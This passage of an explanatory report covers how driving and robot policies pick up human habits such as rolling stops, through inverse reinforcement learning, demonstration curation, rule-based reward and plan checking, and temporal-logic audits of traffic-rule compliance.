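- The driver wants to save time and chooses well.
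- The driver has no preference and rolls through out of fixed habit.
- The driver wants to stop and reliably does the opposite.

The formula allows the third explanation, absurd as it sounds, because making both β and the difference in reward negative leaves their product at 5.3. Watching the driver at more junctions doesn't rule it out, because a planner can choose against its own reward at those junctions too.

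Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The habit explanation is probably simpler than either, since a realistic account of a person has to specify the form and strength of many biases. Choosing the simplest explanation could therefore lead a researcher to the wrong answer.

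Their poker example shows how beliefs add to the problem. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she is winning. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her rewards are exactly opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone can't supply them. For driving, modest assumptions rule out the worst explanation, that a driver always does the opposite of what they want. If nearly all drivers want to avoid crashes and plan the same way throughout a trip, such a driver would soon crash. Habit is harder to rule out, since a driver can roll through a familiar junction without weighing anything.

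### Ways to narrow the answer

Varied situations help most when the researcher can trust the model of how people choose. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify that reward, up to a constant that affects no choice. Observing two groups that share a reward but weigh the future differently can also work. Fleet logs are well suited to this because they cover dry and icy roads, open and hidden junctions, and cars with different brakes. The weak point is the assumption that the reward stays the same, since drivers on ice may be different people from those who drive only in good weather.

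Asking drivers about their behaviour provides evidence that is missing from speed traces. A driver who rolls through a stop sign and says the rule is pointless at an empty junction probably endorses the habit, while one who says everybody should stop may be describing a lapse. But even the order of the questions can change people's accounts of their own values, and many people don't notice their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore doubt that self-assessment can settle what a person values. It still helps distinguish between explanations that fit the log equally well.

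People may also behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. A driving instructor might slow down much earlier than necessary to make the reason for stopping obvious. A researcher who took this for ordinary driving would overestimate how much the instructor values going slowly.

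Known facts about a person's options and aims can also narrow the possible explanations of their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treated the reward as known, because a server wants to win the game. The researchers could then infer what players believed about their chances with each serve. Another study they cite looked at readers of serial fiction, who can always stop reading. It set the value of stopping to zero, which let the researchers measure everything else relative to it.

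A researcher inferring values from driving logs can also record what each driver was able to see and do. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns that, without this information, a flexible reward function can mistake unavailable options and errors in the data for preferences. A driver whose van is too slow to overtake would look patient, and one who can't see a cyclist behind a parked lorry would look reckless.

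### How selfish are merging drivers?

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a social trade-off from real traffic. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight people give to another person's outcome. In their model, a driver tries to maximise

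cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

An angle φ of 0° means the driver considers only their own reward. At 45° they weigh their own reward and the other driver's equally, at 90° they consider only the other driver's, and at −45° they try to do better than the other driver.

The researchers used recordings of US Highway 101 to learn the reward functions, which covered factors such as delay, comfort and distance between cars. They then predicted how each driver would move for many possible angles and kept the angle whose prediction was closest to what the driver did. They tested the method on 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic.

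| Prediction method | Squared error in position, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: other cars simply keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Drivers react to each other, all selfish | 0.95 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The angle helps predict movement, but it is less certain that it measures a value, because the estimate can change within seconds. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish when leaving too small a gap, generous when dropping back, and selfish again when closing the gap once the other car was in. A value should be more stable than that. The driver may have had one steady preference throughout, to let a single car in without losing more time than necessary.

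Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than non-merging drivers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a merging driver is running out of lane, and the same person may be generous a minute later when someone else needs to merge. The researchers also report that they can estimate the angle only when the cars strongly affect each other. In a simulation where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate during the merge but drifted away afterwards.

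*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) objects that some rewards, such as avoiding a crash, belong to both drivers. If a driver loses 2 points by making room and the other driver gains 3, making room is worthwhile only if φ is above about 34°. If making room also prevents a possible crash worth 1 point to each of them, the driver loses 1 and the other gains 4, so any angle above about 14° is enough. The same courtesy therefore looks much less generous when the researcher counts the shared benefit.

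Later work still uses the angle but estimates it differently. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes software that keeps a range of plausible angles for each vehicle and updates it as the vehicle moves. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about the angle, but it can't show whether an angle is the right description.

Values are also harder to infer when drivers interact, because each driver's behaviour depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to identify the reward from one fixed pair of strategies. Sometimes researchers can't even find a substitute reward that reliably predicts how someone would respond to a different strategy. For example, if the cars on a motorway always let merging drivers in, the log can't show what those drivers would do if refused.

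### Rules nobody wrote down

A driver may avoid an action because it earns a low reward or because they treat it as forbidden. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) start with a known reward, such as reaching a destination quickly, and look for the forbidden actions that would best explain why the recorded behaviour differs from what that reward predicts. Their method adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever makes the recorded behaviour most likely. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people moving around an obstacle.

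Suppose the stop-sign log also contained three approaches with a pedestrian waiting, and the driver stopped fully each time. If pedestrians made no difference, the probability of three full stops in a row would be 0.005³, or one in eight million. Under the rule "never roll through when a pedestrian is waiting", it would be 1. Nobody gave the researcher that rule, and the researcher learns more about the drivers' standards from it than from the 995 rolling stops.

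The method could not recover the written law from the same log, because the 995 rolling stops would be impossible if full stops were a strict rule for these drivers. Even a single driver who rolled past a waiting pedestrian would rule out a strict constraint against doing so.

Three stops also can't show whether drivers are following a rule or a strong preference. If a waiting pedestrian reversed the odds to 199 to 1 in favour of stopping, the probability of seeing all three stops would be 98.5 per cent. To tell the difference, a researcher would need cases where drivers had more to gain from rolling through, because drivers with only a preference should eventually do so if the gain is large enough, while those following a rule should still stop.

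### Testing on new people and new roads

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (October 2026) tests unusually carefully whether preferences carry over from one person to another. The study used ten pairs of people driving next to each other. For each of 900 samples, software generated the movements a vehicle could make over the next three seconds and picked the one closest to what the driver did. The researchers then found the weights on features of the movement that made those picks most likely. They repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out a different pair and testing the weights on that pair.

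This is a stronger test than predicting more driving by the same people, although ten pairs is a small sample. The design also includes normative assumptions. It allowed no negative weights, which rules out reversed preferences. The software scored each option against what the partner actually did next, so that errors in predicting the partner would not distort the weights. But the drivers had to guess what their partners would do, so some of their wrong guesses may appear in the results as preferences.

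Scale lets a reward take more factors into account. Rawat and Rust describe a route-choice model with 360 million parameters, which Google researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This is strong evidence that the method can predict what people choose, but weaker evidence about why they choose it. Tran and colleagues find little research that tests learned rewards against real changes, such as a new toll, or on a different road network.

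Better estimation doesn't remove the need for a good model of choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) simplifies the calculation considerably, but notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward when people don't choose in the way the model assumes. That reward may not reflect what those people value, and researchers can't tell this from the result alone, so it is worth checking the reward on people and roads that were not used in the fit.

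### From people to data to policy

Someone reading a fleet log may want to know what the demonstrators valued, what reward best explains the data, or what a policy trained on the data will do in a new situation. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next.

The reward that best explains the data may not match any individual driver's. Suppose half the drivers in a log always stop and the other half always roll through. The odds of stopping are even, so the fitted difference in reward is ln 1, or zero. This implies indifference between stopping and rolling through, although every driver has a firm habit.

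Filtering recordings can also hide the values of the people who made them. Suppose teleoperators check a glass for cracks in 80 per cent of their recordings, and the company keeps only the fastest fifth because it wants quick demonstrations. The check takes time, so none of the recordings it keeps includes one. A policy trained on them would skip the check, even though the operators usually made it.

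A policy trained on the data may depart from the reward that explains the data. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a policy can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even if the learning method never recovers that reward. This helps a developer whose cars stay on familiar kinds of road, but it also makes good driving on those roads weak evidence that the developer has found what the expert wanted.

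Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that the problem goes beyond any one method. Even when an AI system pursues a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people observe it, its behaviour there may not determine what it will do elsewhere. This is because different beliefs about how the world works can fit the same observations.

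In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments. In the observed data, the first works for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent. The AI then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Under one set of beliefs that fits the data, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under another set that fits equally well, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. An observer who knows the AI's exact goal therefore still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

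A self-driving car has the same problem if it has learned to slow down outside a school because of the parked cars instead of the children. A developer couldn't tell which cue the policy had learned from knowing that the drivers it learned from valued safety. They would have to test the car on a street with children and no parked cars.

The result still allows some predictions. Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when an observer can rule out an action in a new setting. Ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in the observed data, so a log with many such streets could support a fairly confident prediction about the next one. But the formula assumes that the system pursues a goal and understands the effects of its actions, and a policy that merely copies drivers may do neither.

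## How can unwanted conduct be kept out of training?

Developers can keep a habit out of a policy if they can define it and find it in the data. Human raters remove what they are instructed to look for, and most automatic methods remove behavior that makes the robot fail, so both can miss a shortcut that completes the task. Developers can also keep the data and change how the policy learns from it, or use other software to check the policy's planned actions.

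### Human raters

According to *Cars that learn from humans*, labellers graded videos of people driving, and Tesla trained on the driving that met Musk's five-star standard. Dhaval Shroff of Tesla rejected the idea that a car that copies people would drive only as well as the average person, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

That standard can favour a smooth rolling stop over a full one. Labellers who grade like a passenger in a hurry will keep the rolling stop in the data, but they may take a star off a jolting full stop and so exclude it. The trained car would consistently put comfort ahead of the law, and that value would come from the grading rule as much as from the drivers.

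Managers influence which faults get attention. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk pressed the accelerator when he thought the car was too deferential at a four-way stop. According to Business Insider reporting summarised by InsideEVs, labellers were told to prioritise flaws that Musk and people who posted videos online had experienced. Four former employees told Reuters (2026) that Tesla often started labelling projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project, on railway crossings, followed reports of Teslas failing to stop at them.

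Speeding got less attention, although one former employee said labellers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced its Mad Max mode. These accounts are based on clips that Reuters did not see, but they suggest that the company is more likely to fix faults that embarrass it than faults that rarely do, such as rolling stops at empty junctions.

Strict grading also uses up a lot of data. Tesla's team found that the network worked poorly with fewer than a million clips and very well after 1.5 million. If one clip in 50 showed a car approaching a stop sign, 1.5 million clips would include 30,000 approaches. If 0.5 per cent of approaches end in a full stop, the rate Elluswamy gave, Tesla would have to search 6 million approaches to find 30,000 full stops, which a fleet of nearly two million cars could supply quickly.

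The harder problem is that few drivers stop fully at an empty junction. Some who do are careful, but others may be lost or reading a message, and a policy that copies them might wait at the line for ten seconds. Tesla pays trained staff to drive in Europe, which gives it more control over such details.

### Scoring demonstrations automatically

Watching every recording is slow, so researchers have developed scores that software can calculate. The simplest scores measure how long a demonstration took or how smooth it was. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a T-shirt-folding project that already sorts its demonstrations into quality tiers by duration.

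Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use a more sophisticated score. Mutual information measures how much the situation *S* reveals about the action *A*:

I(*S*; *A*) = H(*A*) − H(*A*|*S*)

H(*A*) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the actions overall, and H(*A*|*S*) is the unpredictability that remains once the situation is known. The score is high when actions vary and the situation explains the variation. If a mug is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an operator who always uses the nearer hand scores 1 bit. An operator who picks a hand at random scores 0, and so does one who always uses the right hand.

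Their method, DemInf, has three steps:

1. Two networks compress the situations and the actions into short lists of numbers.
2. The software compares each moment with its nearest neighbours in the data to estimate how much that moment adds to the mutual information.
3. It averages the estimates over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

Training on the remaining data improved results by 5 to 10 per cent on the robomimic tasks. But the score does not measure whether the actions are right. Suppose two drivers both do 30 mph away from stop signs, and the two situations are equally common. One who always stops at the signs and one who always rolls through them at 5 mph would both score 1 bit.

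The score could still detect shortcuts that rely on information the robot lacks. In Maniformer's hidden-block experiment, some operators could see the block when the robot's cameras couldn't. Their choice of hand would appear random from the robot's camera images, so DemInf should score their demonstrations lower than those of operators who made the robot look first.

### Tracing behaviour back to demonstrations

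Influence functions estimate how one training example changes what a policy does, without retraining the policy. Let θ stand for the numbers that training adjusts, ℓ(*z*) for the policy's error on example *z*, and *f* for whatever the developer wants to measure. The effect on *f* of giving *z* slightly more weight is

−∇*f*ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The last term, ∇ℓ(*z*), shows how the error on *z* changes with θ. C describes how sharply the average training error curves, and so how much a change in θ would raise the error on the rest of the data. ∇*f* shows how the measured behaviour changes with θ. Multiplying the result by −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, gives an estimate of the effect of deleting *z*.

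The invented stop-sign log is simple enough to check the formula by hand. It has 995 passes at 5 mph and 5 full stops, and a policy trained on squared error passes the line at 4.975 mph. If *f* is that speed, ∇*f* is 1 and C is 2. For a full stop, ∇ℓ is 2 × 4.975 = 9.95, and the formula gives −4.975. Deleting one full stop should therefore raise the speed by 4.975/1,000, or 0.004975 mph. Recalculating the average without that stop gives an increase of 0.00498 mph. Deleting a rolling pass lowers the speed by only 0.000025 mph, so each full stop has 199 times as much influence as each rolling pass.

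A large network has too many parameters to calculate C⁻¹ exactly, so researchers use approximations. They also have to choose *f*. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose how often the robot succeeds:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 25 to 100 times, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Estimate how much each demonstration made the actions in each run more likely.
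4. Multiply those effects by the run's score and average them over all the runs.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals or, when choosing from new data, add those with the highest.

In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations the arm slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, a change the robot couldn't see. Under the original policy, the robot slid the bin and failed in every run. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs.

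In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The policy had linked a white background with pulling horizontally, and it did so even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. CUPID identified the demonstrations responsible, and the success rate rose from 44 to 84 per cent. On a task that involved tying a rope around a cleat, CUPID improved the success rate by an average of 38 per cent.

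Lee and colleagues define *f* by example instead. Their method, QoQ, published in March 2026, starts with a small validation set of demonstrations that show the desired behaviour. It calculates the direction in which each moment in the training data pushes the policy, and compares this with the push from each moment in the validation set. It keeps only the score for the closest match, because a good example of grasping is little help in learning how to reach. It then averages these scores over each demonstration and selects the demonstrations with the highest averages.

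Given 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drink can in a bin in simulation, QoQ selected almost only successful ones. A policy trained on that selection succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best rival method. For a real robot grasping a banana, the figures were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent. QoQ can also use failures to select data. In a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times and subtracted points from demonstrations that resembled its 15 failures. Training on the selected data worked better than training on all of it.

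### Does selection improve on using everything?

Agia and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. Xu and colleagues tested this more systematically with 300 successful demonstrations by six operators of mixed skill. In the simulated task shown here, the robot fits a square nut onto a peg. A policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time.

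| How the demonstrations were chosen | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest first | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most distinctive paths first | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Selecting demonstrations with distinctive paths did far worse than random selection when only a quarter of the data was kept. Of the 75 demonstrations kept, 51 came from the less skilled operators and two from the most skilled. CUPID's gains over random selection were not statistically significant, and no selected subset did significantly better than all the data. CUPID also took 36 hours of processor time to score the demonstrations, and rankings based on three separately trained policies agreed only weakly.

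The measured benefit of selecting demonstrations can also depend on how policies are tested. Xu and colleagues first reported the best of several saved versions of each policy, and keeping only the shortest 75 per cent of demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. When they tested only the final versions, with more runs and different starting conditions, success was 80.5 per cent with all the demonstrations and 79.5 per cent with only the shortest 75 per cent.

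Selection has produced much larger gains elsewhere. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed simulated demonstrations with ten successful runs on a real robot. Their method builds on CUPID but avoids picking many demonstrations that help in the same way. It chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations and reached an average success rate of 85.8 per cent over three real tasks, compared with 73.3 per cent for CUPID. Using all 1,200 gave 25.8 per cent, as did using a random 600.

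The results probably differ because the datasets contained different kinds of demonstrations to remove. Zhu and colleagues had many simulated demonstrations that transferred poorly to a real robot, and many of Lee and colleagues' demonstrations had failed. In the nut-and-peg test, every demonstration had succeeded in the environment where the policy would run. A company trying to remove shortcuts often has similar data, because the operators who took them still completed the task.

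### Shortcuts that succeed

Researchers judged all these methods by how often the robot completed its task. CUPID gives a successful run +1 whether or not the robot worked carefully. It reduced bin-sliding only because sliding had begun to fail. If the bin had still slid but scratched the floor, and the researchers had counted those runs as successes, CUPID's scores would have given no basis for removing the sliding demonstrations.

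Rare harm is also likely to go unnoticed. If skipping a check for cracks in a glass causes a visible failure once in 500 runs, the chance of seeing no such failure is 95 per cent in 25 test runs and 82 per cent (0.998¹⁰⁰) in 100. The check also adds movements that can go wrong. If the robot sometimes drops the glass while turning it to inspect it, CUPID could rank the careful demonstrations below the careless ones.

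Choosing short demonstrations is riskier still, because precautions take time. In the nut-and-peg task, the shortest quarter of demonstrations lasted 159 time steps on average, compared with 269 for the full set. Most of the short ones came from skilled operators, so good technique probably explains much of the difference. But a developer can't tell from duration alone whether an operator worked efficiently or left out a check, and the better results in the table would encourage the developer to keep choosing short demonstrations.

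Filtering demonstrations by scores that favor predictability could also remove careful behavior. In the bin test, DemInf tended to give lower scores to demonstrations of picking up the bin, because they varied more than demonstrations of sliding it. The resulting policies went back to sliding. An operator who waits whenever a colleague comes near also moves less predictably than one who never waits, especially if the cameras don't show the colleague.

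In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested whether scores could detect a wrong action at a single moment. In 40 per cent of the simulated demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Smoothness scores usually ranked these demonstrations above the good ones. Policies trained on the smoothest demonstrations succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent without selection, though the drop could be chance because there were three training runs for each. Selecting by the best score, which was based on where the arm went as well as how it moved, gave 48.0 per cent. Training on good demonstrations alone gave 62.7 per cent.

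Even finding the bad demonstrations may not be enough. In Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), the score that best separated good demonstrations from bad produced a policy that succeeded only 13.3 per cent of the time, while a less accurate score led to 90.0 per cent. The experiment was unusual because 64 of its 80 demonstrations were bad and each score was used to keep 60, so at least 44 bad ones always remained, and the result depended heavily on which ones.

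A skipped precaution is harder to find than a dropped object because the movement stays smooth and the final success check doesn't reveal it. Developers could adapt these methods to look for skipped precautions. With CUPID, they could score a run −1 if the robot finished the job without checking the glass. With QoQ, they could fill the validation set with careful demonstrations and use careless successes as the bad examples. The influence formula also works if *f* is the force on a door or the speed at a stop line.

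The experiments described here don't test those versions. To test each one, someone would have to define the precaution and recognise it in the recordings, and the test runs would have to include situations where it matters. A map and a speed trace may be enough to recognise the precaution at stop signs, but someone may have to watch the video to recognise it with a glass.

### Keeping the data but changing the lesson

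Deleting a recording to remove unwanted conduct also removes any useful driving in it. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may then merge skilfully into heavy traffic, and the policy could learn from the merge. If such merges are rare in the data, a strict filter makes the car better at obeying stop signs but worse at merging.

Relabelling can keep the merge in the training data. The developer changes the target speed at the stop line to zero and leaves the rest of the clip unchanged. But the video still shows what happened when the driver didn't stop. At 5 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres in two seconds, so after a two-second stop the new path no longer matches the camera's position. Other drivers might also have behaved differently if the car had stopped. Simulators that rebuild recorded streets can generate new images, but the developer then has to trust that the simulated traffic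 behaves realistically.

Reweighting keeps every clip and counts the good ones more often. It works best when good examples are fairly common. In the stop-sign log, full stops were so rare that they needed a 19,700-fold weight.

A developer can also keep bad conduct in the data and label it, as Physical Intelligence does with the "positive" and "negative" labels in its RECAP method. A car company could label each stop in its driving data as full or rolling, train on both, and always request a full stop when the policy drives. The policy would still learn steering and merging from the drivers who made rolling stops.

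This has two drawbacks. If full stops are very rare, the policy sees too few to learn reliably what the mark means. The unwanted behaviour also remains in the network, so a changed setting or a software fault could bring it back.

Developers can also create bad examples artificially. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo on about 60 days of recorded driving and found that imitation alone wasn't enough. They altered some recorded paths so that the car went off course, which sometimes led to collisions or to leaving the road, and penalised the policy for those outcomes. The policy could therefore learn from collisions without any real ones. The method is less suited to unwritten courtesies, because developers must be able to calculate when the policy has violated one.

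### Adding rewards for following rules

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy was trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, with simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most difficult situations, it failed over 38 per cent less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. The rewards covered only safety, so the policy could still have learned to roll through an empty junction without stopping.

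*CaRL* (2025), by Jaeger and colleagues, makes the rules part of the reward. The policy earns points for completing its route, and an infraction reduces the points or ends the run. It learns without human demonstrations, so it can't copy bad habits or courtesy from people.

Combining the two requires deciding how much weight to give each. Suppose a policy earns *r* points for a full stop and loses one point for each unit of KL divergence from human driving. The highest-scoring policy then multiplies the human odds of a full stop, which are 5 to 995 in the stop-sign log, by e^*r*.

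| Points for a full stop | Full stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

A small reward therefore barely changes a nearly universal habit. The last row multiplies the odds by about 19,700, the same factor as in reweighting, but the policy can now practise stopping at thousands of simulated junctions instead of relying on five recorded drivers.

The policy also learns exactly what the reward measures. If a speed below 5 km/h counts as a stop, it may learn to cross the stop line at 4.9 km/h. If the reward requires zero speed, it may stop for an instant without leaving time to check for traffic. Very large penalties can make the car follow rules too rigidly, so that it brakes sharply to avoid touching a line or doesn't pass a fallen bin. The developer then has to add exceptions and judge, for each one, when breaking the rule is acceptable.

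### Checking the policy's plans

A car's software can also check a policy's plan against hand-written rules before the car carries it out, and replace the plan if it breaks one. *Look* lists published results for one learned planner, tested in a simulator with reactive traffic. Rule-based refinement raised its score from 82.8 to 92.9 out of 100 on a standard set of situations, and from 69.2 to 82.0 on a harder set. The simulator gave the software a detailed map and perfect information about nearby objects.

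Rules help less when the car has to rely on its cameras. Look tested UniAD, an end-to-end system whose learned planner already adjusted its plans to avoid predicted collisions but still crashed often. Look also tried sixteen hand-written planners in its place. All sixteen had fewer collisions for the time they drove, but only two also completed more of the route, and the others drove more slowly. Overall, nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower.

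A rule that limits speed or acceleration can prevent a manoeuvre that would have avoided a crash. In one scenario, another car steered towards the test car. The test car accelerated away when UniAD's planner was driving, but was hit when the slower, hand-written planner was driving.

A check also fails when it uses the same wrong information as the policy. In Brussels, a rule against speeding would have allowed 50 km/h wherever the car misread a 30 km/h zone. Someone also has to write each rule, which is realistic for stop signs but much harder for every precaution a person might take in a kitchen.

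Even when the check works, the habit remains in the policy. A car that plans to roll through every stop sign may stop at all of them because other software intervenes, but it will roll through them if that software fails or an engineer removes it. The company can still learn from the interventions by logging each original plan next to the corrected one and counting how often the policy would have broken the rule on its own.

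## How can a trained policy be audited for its norms?

An auditor can test whether a policy has picked up a norm by writing the norm as an exact rule, then comparing how often the policy and the people in its training data break it. This takes four steps:

1. Write the rule so precisely that a program can check it.
2. Run the program on the training data and count how often people break the rule.
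3. Run it on the policy's own driving, in situations that match those in the data.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the sign or the speed of other cars, and see whether the policy's conduct changes.

The first three steps show whether the policy behaves like its demonstrators, and the fourth helps show what the policy responds to. Most published studies cover one or two of these steps, because few people have access to both a commercial policy and its training data.

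### Writing the rule

Traffic law leaves a lot to the judgement of courts, but a program needs exact thresholds. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated several German rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. With the names shortened, their stop-sign rule is

G((crossing line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⇒ O(G[0, 3 s](line ahead ∧ standing still)))

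| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now on |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be too |
| O | At least once, now or earlier |
| G[0, 3 s] | At every moment of the three seconds that follow |

A car must stand still in front of the line at a stop sign for three seconds before crossing it, unless a working traffic light controls the junction. A car counts as crossing the line when the line is ahead of it at one time step and no longer ahead at the next.

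The thresholds matter as much as the logic. Maierhofer and colleagues treat a car as standing still only if it is moving slower than 0.1 metres per second (0.36 km/h), and the stop line as ahead only if it is within one metre. A driver who stops for two seconds breaks this rule, and so does one who stops two metres back and then rolls across the line. Both would pass the 5 km/h test in Yaak's search example. An auditor should therefore repeat the count with several thresholds and report how much the result changes.

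The formula can also miss violations in a long recording. O has no time limit, so after a stop at one sign, a rolling stop at the next would count as compliant. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by checking one junction at a time.

Writing rules by hand is slow, and language models can do only part of the work. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, trained one to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road situations they cover. It found about 95 per cent of the correct matches, but roughly a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. Without that training, about four in five were wrong. A lawyer would still have to check the matches before anyone used them to judge whether a car had broken the law.

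### Counting violations by people

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their stop-sign rule to drone recordings of two German junctions and found that about 90 per cent of vehicles complied. Most violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

The 90 per cent compliance rate is misleading because most of the recorded vehicles never reached a stop sign. A rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as kept whenever A doesn't happen. If 80 of every 100 vehicles came from a road without a stop sign, all ten violations would come from the other 20, and half of the drivers who reached the sign would have broken the rule. An auditor needs to divide the violations by the number of encounters with the sign, not by the number of vehicles.

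*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the same group, checked more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Each recording lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the maximum speed | 77.9% |
| Don't brake hard without a reason | 94.9% |
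| Don't pass faster traffic lanes on the right | 99.2% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

A policy that copied these drivers perfectly would break at least one rule in most clips. The safe-distance rule was lenient because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits software better than people. A car following another at 120 km/h therefore needs a gap of only about 13 metres.

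Very few vehicles broke two rules within the same clip, since the failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65 per cent and 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one. Most drivers who followed too closely did not also exceed the maximum speed. A single score for lawful driving would not show this, and a policy trained on all these drivers could learn both habits.

The checking program also makes mistakes. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones in 200 driving scenes. The labels cover the facts that rules depend on, such as whether one car is following another or which traffic light applies. Agreement was 0.93 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, excluding the 2 to 3 per cent of cases that were ambiguous. But a rule combines several labels. If each of four labels were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors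 were independent, all four would be right only 81 per cent of the time.

Such errors matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose a policy breaks a rule in 1 per cent of 1,000 encounters, and the program wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It would report about 30 violations, about 20 of them false. Someone has to watch the flagged clips, and a sample of the others to find violations the program missed.

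A program that relies on the car's own perception, as the red-light measures of Sudhakar and colleagues do, can miss violations at lights the car didn't detect.

### Matching the situations

A policy can look more law-abiding than people simply because it drives in different places. In the earlier example, nine in ten drivers rolled through an open junction and two in ten rolled through one where a hedge hid the side road. If open junctions make up 80 per cent of the training data, people roll through 76 per cent of the time overall. A policy that copies them exactly, but meets open junctions only 20 per cent of the time and hedged ones otherwise, rolls through 34 per cent of the time. It seems to have lost more than half of the habit, although it rolls through each kind of junction as often as people do.

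The comparison therefore has to use the same kind of junction, with similar traffic and visibility, and ideally the same one. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, filmed six junctions in four Chinese cities from drones and measured the gap in oncoming traffic that turning drivers accepted. The median ranged from 3.6 seconds in Changchun to 7.55 seconds at one junction in Chongqing. At another Chongqing junction it was 5.0 seconds, so even a figure for the same city could be a poor baseline. Some of the Chongqing samples are small, but junction layout clearly matters.

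Measuring violations per kilometre makes matching harder, because a route with more junctions offers more chances to break a rule. Even so, the rates can differ so much between rules that a model's compliance at red lights is a poor guide to its compliance at stop signs. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that Transfuser, a driving model tested in simulation, had at most 0.21 red-light violations per kilometre across four sets of routes. On one of those sets it also had 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometre, the highest stop-sign rate in the study. Another model, LMDrive, had no stop-sign violations on that set but up to 2.89 red-light violations per kilometre elsewhere.

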